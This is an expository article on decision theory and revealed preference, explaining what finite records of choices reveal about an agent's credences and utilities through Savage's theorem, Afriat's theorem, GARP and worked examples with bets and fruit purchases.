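# What finitely many choices reveal about an agent's credences and utilities

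## What a finite list of choices is meant to reveal

Decision theory explains an agent's choices by its credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and its utilities, which are numbers representing how much it wants each possible outcome. An observer sees only the choices, and since the 1920s philosophers, statisticians and economists have been working out how to infer the credences and utilities from them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a method in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage published what became the standard one in 1954. Both methods assume that the agent has preferences over infinitely many options. But a real agent, whether a person in a laboratory or a language model, can answer only finitely many questions, and its answers usually fit many different combinations of credences and utilities.

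### One choice and its explanations

In a forced choice, an agent must pick exactly one of the listed options. For example, an agent might be offered either €100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry, or €40 whatever the weather. An agent that takes the bet on rain may be almost sure of rain and like €100 only a little better than €40. Or it may think rain is unlikely but value €100 far more than €40.

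Let receiving nothing have utility 0 and €40 utility 1, and write r for the utility of €100 and p for the credence in rain. The bet is then worth p × r to the agent, and the sure €40 is worth 1. The bet is worth 1.2 if p = 0.8 and r = 1.5, but also if p = 0.3 and r = 4. Choosing the bet rules out every combination in which p × r is below 1, such as p = 0.3 with r = 1.5. It barely limits the credence alone, because for any p above zero, some r is large enough to make the bet attractive.

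The standard vocabulary comes from Savage. A state is a way the world might be, an outcome is what the agent gets, and an act is an assignment of an outcome to each state. Sets of states are events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, going for a walk without an umbrella is the act that assigns a wet walk to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. An agent maximizes subjective expected utility if it always picks the act f with the highest value of

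U(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the agent's credence in s, f(s) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u is its utility. The zero and the unit of u are a matter of convention, like those of a temperature scale: add a constant to every utility, or multiply them all by the same positive number, and every choice stays as it was. Giving nothing a utility of 0 and €40 a utility of 1 therefore assumed only that the agent prefers €40 to nothing. The number r is a different matter. It compares the step from nothing to €100 with the step from nothing to €40, and no change of scale alters it.

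### Savage's theorem

Savage's result is a representation theorem. Under such a theorem, as Andrews explains in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a credence paired with a utility, would produce it. Savage starts from an agent's ranking of all acts, where an act is any possible assignment of outcomes to states, and imposes seven axioms on the ranking. Pawitan and Lee (2021) go through the axioms one at a time in *On rereading Savage*.

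The agent must rank every pair of acts, without cycles. Under the sure-thing principle, states in which two acts have the same outcome must not affect which act the agent prefers. The agent must rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and if it would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for a small prize, it must have the same preference for a large one. Pawitan and Lee think these last two requirements separate belief from value. The requirements make it possible to compare credences using bets with the same prize. For example, an agent that would rather win €100 if it rains than if it stays dry thinks rain is more likely, however much it values €100. The agent must also prefer at least one act to another. A sixth axiom requires that the states can be divided very finely, and a seventh extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

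If a ranking satisfies all seven axioms, then exactly one credence function represents it, together with a utility function that is unique up to its zero and unit. This uniqueness depends on the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state, as Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann noted in remarks recounted in *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016). The pair is also unique only among pairs that combine by the expected-utility formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that some other formula might represent the same ranking, and that the derived pair need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

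### Where the theorem needs infinity

Getting from "rain is less likely than dry weather" to "rain has credence 0.347" requires the infinite supply of acts. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) describes the construction. It divides the states into n events that the agent thinks equally likely, like the tickets of a lottery it regards as fair, and finds the largest number k of tickets that, taken together, the agent thinks no likelier than rain. The agent's credence in rain is the limit of k/n as n grows. An agent with credence 0.347 would rather stake the prize on rain than on three tickets out of ten, but would rather stake it on four tickets than on rain, which places the credence between 0.3 and 0.4. A hundred tickets narrow this to between 0.34 and 0.35. Every finite lottery leaves an interval, and deriving even that interval requires assuming that the agent regards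 the tickets as equally likely, which is a further claim about its credences. Forced choices cannot confirm that claim directly, because an agent that must pick one option cannot show a tie.

Savage's sixth axiom guarantees that the set of states can always be divided more finely. If the agent thinks event X is more likely than event Z, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many pieces, each so unlikely that adding it to Z still leaves X more likely. Savage argued for this by saying that one could always toss a coin enough times to make the probability of each particular sequence of heads and tails negligible. Neth gives a short proof that the axiom requires infinitely many states. With finitely many states, some event would be the least likely of those with any likelihood. The axiom would require dividing the states into pieces that are each less likely than this event.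 But the pieces together make up the whole set of states, so at least one of them must have some likelihood, contradicting the choice of that event as the least likely.

Unless the states can be finely divided, an agent's choices do not determine unique credences. If the only states are rain and dry weather, an agent with credence 0.6 in rain and one with credence 0.8 make identical choices between bets with the same prize. Having infinitely many states is not enough either. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, gives an example that can be pictured as a pointer on a dial marked from 0 to 1. One agent has credence 2/3 that the pointer is stuck at the halfway mark and spreads the rest evenly over the dial; another has credence 3/4 that it is stuck there and also spreads the rest evenly. Both think any region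 that includes the halfway mark is likelier than any region that doesn't, and when two regions both include it or both lack it, they think the longer one is likelier, so they rank all the regions the same way.

The richness can come from the outcomes instead. Peter Wakker proved a theorem in 1989, which *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) restates, for outcomes that form a continuum, like sums of money that could be divided without limit. Preferences then determine a unique credence, and determine utility up to the choice of zero and unit, even with a handful of states, provided at least two separate events matter to the agent. Gaifman and Liu write in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that with finitely many events, preferences generally constrain credence and utility without determining them, and they add in a footnote that this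 holds even for infinitely many outcomes. The footnote is right about outcomes with gaps between them but too sweeping for a continuum. For example, if the only states are rain and no rain, and the available outcomes have utilities 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without end, every credence in rain between 0.55 and 0.85 ranks all acts the same way.

Determining an agent's credences and utilities therefore requires infinitely many comparisons, and no observer can collect that many. As Andrews remarks, Savage's theorem assumes that the agent has a preference in every conceivable comparison, and axioms of continuity have no content for a finite collection of options. Some of the comparisons also involve impossible acts. Savage gives the example of a cook with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, who can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer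 first. For the theorem to apply, the cook must also have preferences about an act that yields a good six-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu show how to do without most of these impossible acts, but their version still needs infinitely many events. The cook's choice among the three possible acts reveals little about credences and utilities, because a cook who breaks the egg straight into the bowl may be confident that it is good or may just dislike washing saucers.

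### Records and the pairs that fit them

A battery is the finite set of choice questions that an observer puts to an agent, and a record is the battery together with the agent's answers. A pair of credence and utility rationalizes a record if maximizing subjective expected utility with that pair would produce the recorded choices. The identified set consists of all the pairs that rationalize the record under stated assumptions. For the single bet on rain, if we assume that the agent prefers more money to less, the identified set contains every p and r with r above 1 and p × r at least 1.

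Identification is called point identification when the identified set has one member, and partial identification when the set has more than one member but still excludes some candidates. According to Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), researchers for most of the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing, and made whatever assumptions would yield a single answer. Adding an assumption can strengthen a conclusion a good deal. If the agent's utility is proportional to money, then r = 2.5, and choosing the bet shows a credence in rain of at least 0.4. Without that assumption, the choice shows only a credence above zero. But under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

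Researchers often summarize an identified set by a lower and an upper bound. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) warns that the set may have gaps between the two. When the set contains pairs of values, bounding each value separately loses more information. For the bet on rain, the separate bounds would be "p above 0" and "r above 1", which would allow p = 0.3 with r = 1.5, a combination the choice had excluded.

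The word "identified" has other uses that are easy to confuse. Manski explains that identification in econometrics concerns the limits on inference that remain however large the sample grows. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert observe in *Preference Identification* (2018) that decision theorists call a model identified when each complete preference ranking goes with a single set of parameters. Savage's theorem identifies credence in this sense. The identified set of a finite record is wider than either use suggests, because it includes both ambiguity that further questions would remove and ambiguity that no question would remove.

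Asking more questions does not necessarily help, even with the removable kind. Chambers and colleagues imagine a subject who ranks the numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. An experimenter asks about pair after pair of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of answers, some continuous ranking agrees with all of them but puts 0 above 1. Whatever the subject's preferences, if the experimenter picks a ranking that fits the answers at each stage, those rankings may even converge to complete indifference. The remedy is to admit only rankings that respect some order known in advance, such as more money being better. Under that restriction, and with questions that eventually spread over the whole range of options, every sequence of fitting rankings converges to the subject's own in the settings they study. Their result for utilities is weaker, since only a suitable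 selection of the fitting utility functions has to converge. For subjective expected utility, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) credits Kübler and Polemarchakis with conditions under which estimates from finite data approach the true preference as observations accumulate. All of these convergence results describe the long run, whereas any actual record of choices is finite.

### Fit, ambiguity and agreement

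An observer with a record of an agent's choices can ask whether any pair of credences and utilities fits the record, which pairs fit, and whether all of those pairs agree on what the observer wants to know. Even when some pairs fit, they can disagree on this.

Suppose the agent that took the bet on rain next chooses between €100 if it rains and €100 if it stays dry, and it picks the bet on dry weather. Then p is at most 1/2, and since p × r is at least 1, r is at least 2. Many pairs still fit, such as a credence of 0.4 with r = 3 or a credence of 0.1 with r = 12, so the choices don't show whether the agent gives rain one chance in ten or four in ten. But on every fitting pair, €100 is worth at least twice as much to the agent as €40. The fitting pairs also support the same prediction about a choice the agent hasn't yet faced. Offered €100 if it stays dry or a sure €40, it should take the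 bet, because it thinks dry weather is at least as likely as rain and it already took the bet on rain. (The one exception is the pair p = 1/2 and r = 2, for which the two options tie.)

Now suppose the agent takes the €40. Its choices then form a cycle, from the bet on dry weather to the bet on rain to the sure money and back. Under what Chambers and colleagues call strong rationalization, if the agent chose only one option, that option must be strictly better than the one it rejected, so no pair fits. Under weak rationalization, the chosen option need only be at least as good, and one pair fits, the one for which all three options tie. But if ties are allowed and nothing else is assumed, an agent that is indifferent to everything fits any record, so a test has content only when some assumption, such as that more money is better, rules that agent out.

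A record of choices can be impossible to fit with a utility function even if it contains no cycle of preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this by asking people to choose between lotteries with stated chances. In Neth's version, many people prefer one million dollars for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both answers. Pawitan and Lee report that Savage himself first chose this way, then changed one of his answers to fit his axioms.

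Testing checks whether any credence and utility fit the recorded choices, and identification works out which ones do. The study of finite records developed around testing, beginning with Afriat's 1967 theorem on purchases from a budget. Andrews, who proposes such tests for language models, notes that if a test captures everything a theory of rationality implies for the data, no other test of the same data can reject a model that passes. Such a model acts as if it had some credence and some utility, but Andrews adds that "both could be terrible", and passing does not identify them.

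## Afriat's theorem and the utility functions a consistent record leaves open

When an agent knows what each option will give it, its credences don't affect its choices, so an observer only has to infer its utility function. The observer can test whether any utility function fits the choices by looking for cycles in the preferences they reveal. This test is simplest for forced choices from short menus. Afriat's theorem extends it to purchases, where the agent picks from the infinitely many bundles of goods it can afford.

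### Forced choices from menus

Suppose an agent picks a concert from a menu of concert, film and museum, and then picks the film over a walk. If we read each choice as a strict preference, the concert must rank above the film and the museum, and the film above the walk. We can draw an arrow from each chosen option to each option it was chosen over. Some utility function fits a record of strict choices if and only if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

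If a path of arrows leads back to its starting point, no utility function fits, because utility would have to fall at every step and yet end up where it started. If there is no such path, we can give each option a utility equal to the number of arrows in the longest path that starts from it. If one option was chosen over another, its longest path is at least one arrow longer, so it gets the higher utility. In the example, the walk and the museum get 0, the film gets 1 and the concert gets 2. If the agent then picked the walk over the concert, the arrows would run from the concert to the film to the walk and back to the concert, so no utility function would fit, even though the agent never reversed its choice between any two options.

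If ties are allowed without restriction, total indifference fits any record, but economists have two ways to allow ties and still have a test that some records can fail. Marcel Richter assumed in 1966 that the observer sees every option the agent would accept from each menu. An acceptable option is then at least as good as everything else on the menu, and strictly better than the options the agent would not accept. Richter's "congruence axiom" forbids any cycle of these comparisons that includes a strict one (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). An agent satisfies the axiom exactly when some complete and transitive ranking puts the acceptable options, and no others, at the top of each menu.

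Richter's result holds for any collection of menus and any kind of option. But a forced choice shows only one option the agent finds acceptable, even if others were also acceptable. To apply the axiom, an observer has to assume that the agent would have accepted nothing else on the menu. The axiom then amounts to the test for cycles of strict choices.

The other way is to combine the choices with an order known in advance, as *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) does. Suppose we know that the agent likes any outing better with €5 added. If it picks the film over the museum plus €5, it likes the film at least as much as the museum plus €5, and therefore strictly more than the museum alone, even though we have allowed for ties. If it also picks the museum over the film plus €5, no utility function that respects the known order fits both choices.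 In general, Nishimura and colleagues prove that some ranking fits the choices and respects the known order if and only if no cycle of choices and known comparisons includes a strict known comparison.

### Purchases from a budget

Prices supply such strict comparisons automatically. If apples cost €1 a kilo and pears cost €2 a kilo, a bundle of one kilo of apples and four kilos of pears costs 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = €9. We write this bundle as (1, 4) and the prices as (1, 2). In general, a bundle x costs p · x at prices p, where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results. A record of purchases lists the bundle xₜ that the agent bought on each occasion t and the prices pₜ it faced. On occasion t, the agent could have bought any bundle that cost no more than xₜ at those prices.

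Economists call xₜ *directly revealed preferred* to a bundle y if y would have cost no more, that is, if pₜ · y ≤ pₜ · xₜ. The preference is strict if y would have cost less. A bundle is *indirectly revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. The strict case depends on local non-satiation, the assumption that any bundle can be improved by an arbitrarily small change. If y cost less than the agent spent, the agent could have afforded a slightly different bundle that is better than y. It chose xₜ instead, so it must strictly prefer xₜ to y.

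The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of direct revealed preference that contains a strict step. Equivalently, if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ when the agent bought xₛ. Afriat called this condition cyclical consistency, and the economist Hal Varian gave it its present name in 1982.

For example, suppose an agent buys (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 1) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs €9, and each time the other bundle would have cost €6, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. With its €9 at prices (1, 2), the agent could have bought (7, 1), which is (4, 1) plus three more kilos of apples. At prices (2, 1) it could have bought (1, 7), which is (1, 4) plus three more kilos of pears. If more fruit is better, a utility function that fits would need

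u(1, 4) ≥ u(7, 1) > u(4, 1) ≥ u(1, 7) > u(1, 4),

which is impossible. The agent buys mostly pears when pears are expensive and mostly apples when apples are expensive. There could be a sensible explanation for this. Its tastes may have changed between the two purchases, or it may take a high price as a sign of quality. The violation shows only that no single, unchanging utility function over bundles of fruit explains both purchases.

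GARP can also fail simply because goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit of good A when A costs 3 and B costs 2, and one unit of B when the prices are reversed. Each purchase is strictly revealed preferred to the other, yet a consumer who only cares about the number of units could have made both. The 1 left over after buying the cheaper good would have bought nothing, so the consumer lost nothing by choosing the more expensive one. The problem disappears if the consumer could have spent the change on at least one divisible good, even if the observer doesn't see purchases of that good. The fruit example doesn't depend on divisibility, because (7, 1) and (1, 7) are in whole kilos.

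Hugh Rose showed in 1958 that with only two goods, it is enough to check each pair of purchases for a reversal. With three goods, longer cycles can occur without any reversal. Suppose an agent buys one cup of tea when tea costs €2, coffee €1 and cocoa €3. It buys one coffee when coffee costs €2, cocoa €1 and tea €3, and one cocoa when cocoa costs €2, tea €1 and coffee €3. Each time, it could have bought two cups of the cheapest drink instead, so its purchases rank tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. No two purchases conflict, because each time the third drink cost more than the €2 the agent spent. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that purchases that pass the pairwise test but fail GARP can be explained by a complete preference, one that compares any two bundles. That preference cannot also be transitive, so no utility function represents it.

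### The theorem and its inequalities

It is easy to see that an agent with a utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse, that GARP is all that a finite record of purchases can tell us about whether the agent maximizes a utility function. As Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem, the following are equivalent for any finite list of purchases, if the goods are divisible:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference ranking fits the purchases.
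2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases.

Like Savage's theorem, Afriat's theorem is a representation theorem, but it needs only the choices the agent actually made. The inequalities in the third statement are the *Afriat inequalities*. We can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ as the utility of an extra euro on occasion t. The term pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ on that occasion, and it is negative if xₛ was cheaper. If xₛ was more expensive, it can be better than xₜ by at most the utility of the extra money. If it was cheaper, it must be worse by at least the utility of the money saved. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments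 in Revealed Preference Theory*, describes solving the inequalities as fitting the data to the conditions that hold at the maximum of a concave function.

The agent that bought whichever fruit was more expensive fails this test too. Each time, the other bundle would have cost €3 less, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false for any positive λ₁ and λ₂.

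The hard part of the proof is getting from GARP to the numbers. Fostel, Scarf and Todd's *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (2003) gives a short argument for the case in which no other bundle on the list would have cost exactly what the agent spent on any occasion. In that case, on at least one occasion, every other bundle on the list would have cost more than the one the agent bought. Otherwise, we could start at any purchase, move to a bundle that would have been cheaper at the prices on that occasion, and keep repeating this step. Since the list is finite, we would eventually return to a purchase we had already visited, completing a cycle of strict steps that violates GARP.

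We set that purchase aside and suppose we have found suitable numbers for all the others. To put it back, we first choose its u low enough to satisfy the inequalities that limit it from above, then choose its λ high enough to satisfy the rest. A high enough λ exists because every other bundle would have cost more on that occasion, so λ multiplies a positive number. Starting from a single purchase and adding the others back in this way produces numbers for the whole list. When two bundles would have cost the same, raising λ doesn't affect the inequality between them, and Fostel and colleagues handle this case with a longer version of the same argument.

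Once we have the numbers, we can write down a utility function. For any bundle x, let

U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)].

Each purchase contributes a linear function of the quantities, and U takes the smallest of their values. The Afriat inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any bundle y that the agent could have afforded on occasion t cost no more than xₜ, so pₜ · (y − xₜ) is at most zero and U(y) is at most uₜ. The agent therefore bought a bundle at least as good as any other it could afford. U is continuous and strictly increasing because each linear function is, and it is concave because the minimum of linear functions is concave.

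A computer can test a long record without checking every possible cycle, which would be impractical because the number of cycles grows exponentially. It can find every indirect comparison in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of purchases, then check whether any of them conflicts with a strict direct comparison. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchase data, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. The test shows only whether a record passes, so economists use separate indices to measure how badly a record fails.

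### One record and two solutions

Suppose an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (3, 0) at prices (1, 2). The first purchase costs €4, when (3, 0) would have cost €3, so (2, 2) is strictly revealed preferred to (3, 0). The second purchase costs €3, when (2, 2) would have cost €6. The agent couldn't have afforded (2, 2) on that occasion, so there is no cycle and the purchases satisfy GARP. Writing u₁ for the utility of (2, 2) and u₂ for that of (3, 0), the Afriat inequalities reduce to

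λ₁ ≤ u₁ − u₂ ≤ 3λ₂.

Let u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Then u₁ can be any number from 1 to 3. Let a and b be the kilos of apples and pears in a bundle. If u₁ = 1, the formula for U gives the smaller of a + b − 3 and a + 2b − 3, which is always a + b − 3. This agent cares only about the total weight of fruit. If u₁ = 3, the formula gives the smaller of a + b − 1 and a + 2b − 3. For this agent, a kilo of pears adds twice as much utility as a kilo of apples until it has two kilos of pears, and after that they add the same.

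Both functions fit both purchases, but they give different rankings of bundles the agent hasn't bought. The function that counts total weight ranks (5, 0) above (2, 2), because five kilos are more than four. The other function assigns utility 2 to (5, 0) and 3 to (2, 2), so it ranks (2, 2) higher.

### Why concavity adds nothing to the test

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is always at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. For example, (2, 2), the bundle halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4), must be worth at least the average of the two. Concavity excludes agents who would rather have a lot of either fruit than some of each. But by Afriat's theorem, if any locally non-satiated utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a concave one does too, so such a record can't refute concavity without refuting utility maximization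 altogether.

One reason is that an agent that dislikes mixtures never buys them. An agent with utility a² + b² spends its whole budget on the cheaper fruit, because buying only that fruit gives the largest sum of squares. An agent with utility a + b does the same. If the prices are equal, the first agent buys only one of the fruits, and the second is indifferent between all the ways of spending its budget. The second agent could therefore produce any record that the first could. Paul Samuelson remarked in 1950 that points where an agent's preferences have the wrong curvature are "shrouded in eternal darkness" in a competitive market, as recounted in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016).

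Polisson and Renou give another reason. A ranking of bundles doesn't determine the sizes of the steps in utility between them. Suppose a fitting utility function ranks three purchases, and the agent could have afforded the lowest when it bought the middle one. For a concave function to fit, the step from the middle purchase to the highest must not be too large compared with the step from the lowest to the middle. The limit depends on what the other two bundles cost when the agent bought the middle one. Since a finite record sets only finitely many such limits, and any numbers in the right order represent the same ranking, we can always make the higher steps small enough. In one of their examples, with three purchases, the utilities 0, 1/2 and 3/4 satisfy the condition.

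An infinite set of purchases can satisfy GARP even though no concave utility function fits it. Reny (2014) gives examples in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, but also proves that GARP still guarantees a strictly increasing utility function on which a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Polisson and Renou point out that concavity also becomes testable when the agent maximizes expected utility over risky prospects, because the differences between utilities then affect its choices and an observer can't adjust them freely.

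Forced choices can reveal a dislike of mixtures that purchases can't. Suppose an agent strictly prefers both (2, 0) and (0, 2) to (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is halfway between the other two, no concave utility function fits, but a² + b² does. An ordinary budget can't present this choice, because an agent that can afford both (2, 0) and (0, 2) can also afford everything between them. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) test whether an agent's preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. This is true of any agent with a concave utility function. They show that GARP is still enough to guarantee convex preferences if the unaffordable bundles form a convex set, so that any mixture of two of them is also unaffordable. For other curved budgets and for finite menus, convexity can be an additional requirement, and they provide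 an algorithm that tests it.

### What a consistent record leaves open

The two choices between outings left some of the ranking open. Of the 24 possible strict orders of the four outings, three put the concert first and the film above the walk, and these differ only in where the museum comes below the concert. Each new choice rules out some of the remaining orders unless the earlier choices already implied it.

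For purchases, Nishimura and colleagues show what all the fitting utility functions agree on if we require only that they be continuous and strictly increasing. These functions all rank bundle x at least as high as bundle y if and only if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, where the chain may also use the fact that more is better. The proof adds an imaginary choice to the record. If no chain leads from x to y, we can suppose that the agent also picked y from a menu containing only x and y. The enlarged record still passes the test, so some utility function fits all the actual purchases and ranks y at least as high as x. If no chain connects the two bundles in either direction, we can't tell from the purchases which one the agent prefers.

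Varian had drawn stronger conclusions by also assuming that utility is concave. For example, the agent that bought (2, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (3, 0) at prices (1, 2) never bought (2.5, 1). At prices (1, 1), that bundle would have cost €3.50, less than the €4 the agent spent, so (2, 2) is strictly better. The bundle is also halfway between (2, 2) and (3, 0). If utility is concave, it is worth at least the average of the two, which is more than (3, 0) is worth. Every concave function that fits the purchases therefore ranks (2.5, 1) between the two bundles the agent bought. Without concavity, the purchases don't determine whether (2.5, 1) is better than (3, 0), because the agent never chose between them and neither contains the other.

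Assuming concavity therefore settles comparisons that the purchases leave open, even though no purchases could show the assumption to be false. Nishimura and colleagues give a case where it can lead an observer to false conclusions about the agent's preferences. A bundle may consist of sums of money that the agent receives in different states of the world, and an agent that enjoys taking risks may prefer a large sum in one state to moderate sums in all of them. Revealed preference alone supports fewer conclusions, but they are correct for any agent that maximizes an increasing utility function.

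Varian's method bounds the agent's indifference curve through any unobserved bundle, which is the set of bundles the agent likes exactly as much as that one. Some bundles are better than the unobserved bundle under every concave utility function that fits the record, and others are worse under every such function. The curve must lie between these two sets. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, note that the bounds can be far apart when there are few purchases and that they tighten as purchases at more prices are added.

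For instance, how many kilos of apples alone would the agent consider as good as (2, 2)? The agent could have bought four kilos of apples for the same €4, so the answer must be at least four. For the agent that counts total weight, the answer is exactly four. For the agent that values pears more until it has two kilos of them, the answer is six. If we use the formula for U, every solution of the Afriat inequalities for these two purchases gives an answer between four and six. But that formula doesn't produce every function that fits the purchases. The smallest of a + b − 1, a + 2b − 3 and (a − 3)/10 + 2b is also concave and increasing and fits both purchases, but it gives an answer of 33. Replacing the 10 with larger numbers raises the answer without limit. The purchases therefore provide a lower bound of four and no upper bound, so the solutions of the inequalities greatly understate how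 much remains open.

Some predictions are more precise. Suppose the agent now faces prices (2, 1) and spends €6, which is exactly enough for (2, 2). Whatever it buys is then revealed preferred to (2, 2). To satisfy GARP, its new bundle must have cost at least €4 at the earlier prices (1, 1), so it must contain at least four kilos of fruit. Since the agent spends exactly €6, it buys at most two kilos of apples and at least two of pears. It could afford three kilos of apples, but the earlier purchase rules out more than two. So when the price of apples doubles and the agent has just enough money to keep buying what it bought before, it won't buy more apples than before.

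These conclusions depend on the agent having a utility function. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that an observer may learn little from Varian's bounds about consumers who pass the pairwise test but don't maximize a utility function, like the one who ranked the three drinks in a circle. They derive other bounds for these consumers.

### Why the numbers are not strengths of desire

Solving the Afriat inequalities gives an estimate of the utility of each purchase, which Crawford and De Rock count as an advantage. Fostel and colleagues warn against attaching too much meaning to these estimates. Suppose an agent buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1). Unlike the earlier agent, it buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper. Each purchase costs €6, and the other bundle would have cost €9 each time. The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. If both λs are 1,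 we can set u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, or u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2. Either bundle can rank first because the agent could never afford the one it didn't buy. Fostel and colleagues prove that, for any number of purchases, if the agent could afford none of the other bundles on each occasion, then for any order of the bundles some solution ranks them that way.

Even when the choices do determine the order, they don't determine how far apart the utilities are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which uses Afriat's theorem to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, makes the standard point that any increasing transformation of a fitting utility function also fits. If utilities of 0, 1 and 2 explain an agent's choices among three options, so do 0, 1 and 1,000. The transformed function may no longer be concave, but it produces the same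 choices from every menu and budget.

Requiring the function to be concave and to come from the Afriat inequalities doesn't solve the problem. The two earlier functions that fit the purchases of (2, 2) and (3, 0) still differ on how the improvement from (3, 0) to (2, 2) compares with the improvement from (3, 0) to (5, 0). For the agent that counts total weight, the first improvement is half as large as the second. For the other agent, it is one and a half times as large. No change of zero and unit could remove this difference. The λs are no better as a measure of how much the agent values money, since we could multiply all the us and λs by the same positive number, and in this example we could also change λ₁ and λ₂ separately within limits.

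In the bet on rain, by contrast, the ratio of the utility of €100 to that of €40 affected whether the agent should accept. Without uncertainty, none of the agent's choices depend on such a ratio.

### Counting the orders of ten outcomes

Ten outcomes can be strictly ordered in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and they form 45 pairs. If the agent makes a forced choice between the outcomes in every pair and its choices contain no cycle, exactly one order fits them. Fewer questions can be enough, because some answers follow from others. For example, if an agent has a utility function and prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C.

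Each question about a pair has two possible answers, so 21 questions allow at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 sets of answers. That is fewer than the number of orders, so some sets of answers would leave more than one order open. At least 22 questions are therefore necessary in the worst case. Merge insertion, a sorting method that uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, never needs more than 22 for ten outcomes.

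An observer learns more from choices over larger menus. If the agent picks its favourite from all ten outcomes, that choice reduces the number of possible orders from 3,628,800 to 362,880. If it keeps picking its favourite from the outcomes that remain, nine choices in total determine the whole order.

Methods like these keep the number of questions low, but they can't detect inconsistency. If the observer never asks a question whose answer already follows from earlier answers, no answer can create a cycle. The agent could answer by tossing a coin, and the observer would still end up with a consistent order. To find out whether the agent has a stable ranking, the observer has to ask some questions even though earlier answers already imply what the reply should be.

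Even an agent's choices between all 45 pairs of ten outcomes determine only how it ranks them. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money from €1 to €10, and the agent always picks the larger sum. Its utility might rise by the same amount with each euro, or it might care a great deal about getting at least €2 and hardly at all about anything beyond that. It would make the same 45 choices in either case, so offering it the same pairs again would not show which utility function it has.

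## Measuring inconsistency, and how hard the test was to pass

Long records of real choices usually contain a cycle. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at different prices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP. No utility function fits any of the other 134 records, so their identified sets are empty. A record can fail because of one careless choice or because all 50 were random, so economists have devised several indices of how serious a failure is. Passes need to be assessed too, because some batteries are so easy that an agent choosing at random would usually pass.

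### Three ways to grade a failure

The most common index is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. GARP treats a purchase as at least as good as any bundle that would have cost no more. To weaken GARP, we pick a number e between 0 and 1 and apply this comparison only to bundles that would have cost no more than e times what the agent spent. In symbols, xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ · xₛ ≤ e × (pₜ · xₜ). Lowering e removes comparisons and so breaks cycles. The CCEI is the largest e at which the record passes or, if there is no largest, the upper limit of such values.

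The agent that bought (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) spent €9 each time, when the other bundle would have cost €6. The cycle remains as long as 9e is more than 6, so the CCEI is 6/9, or about 0.67.

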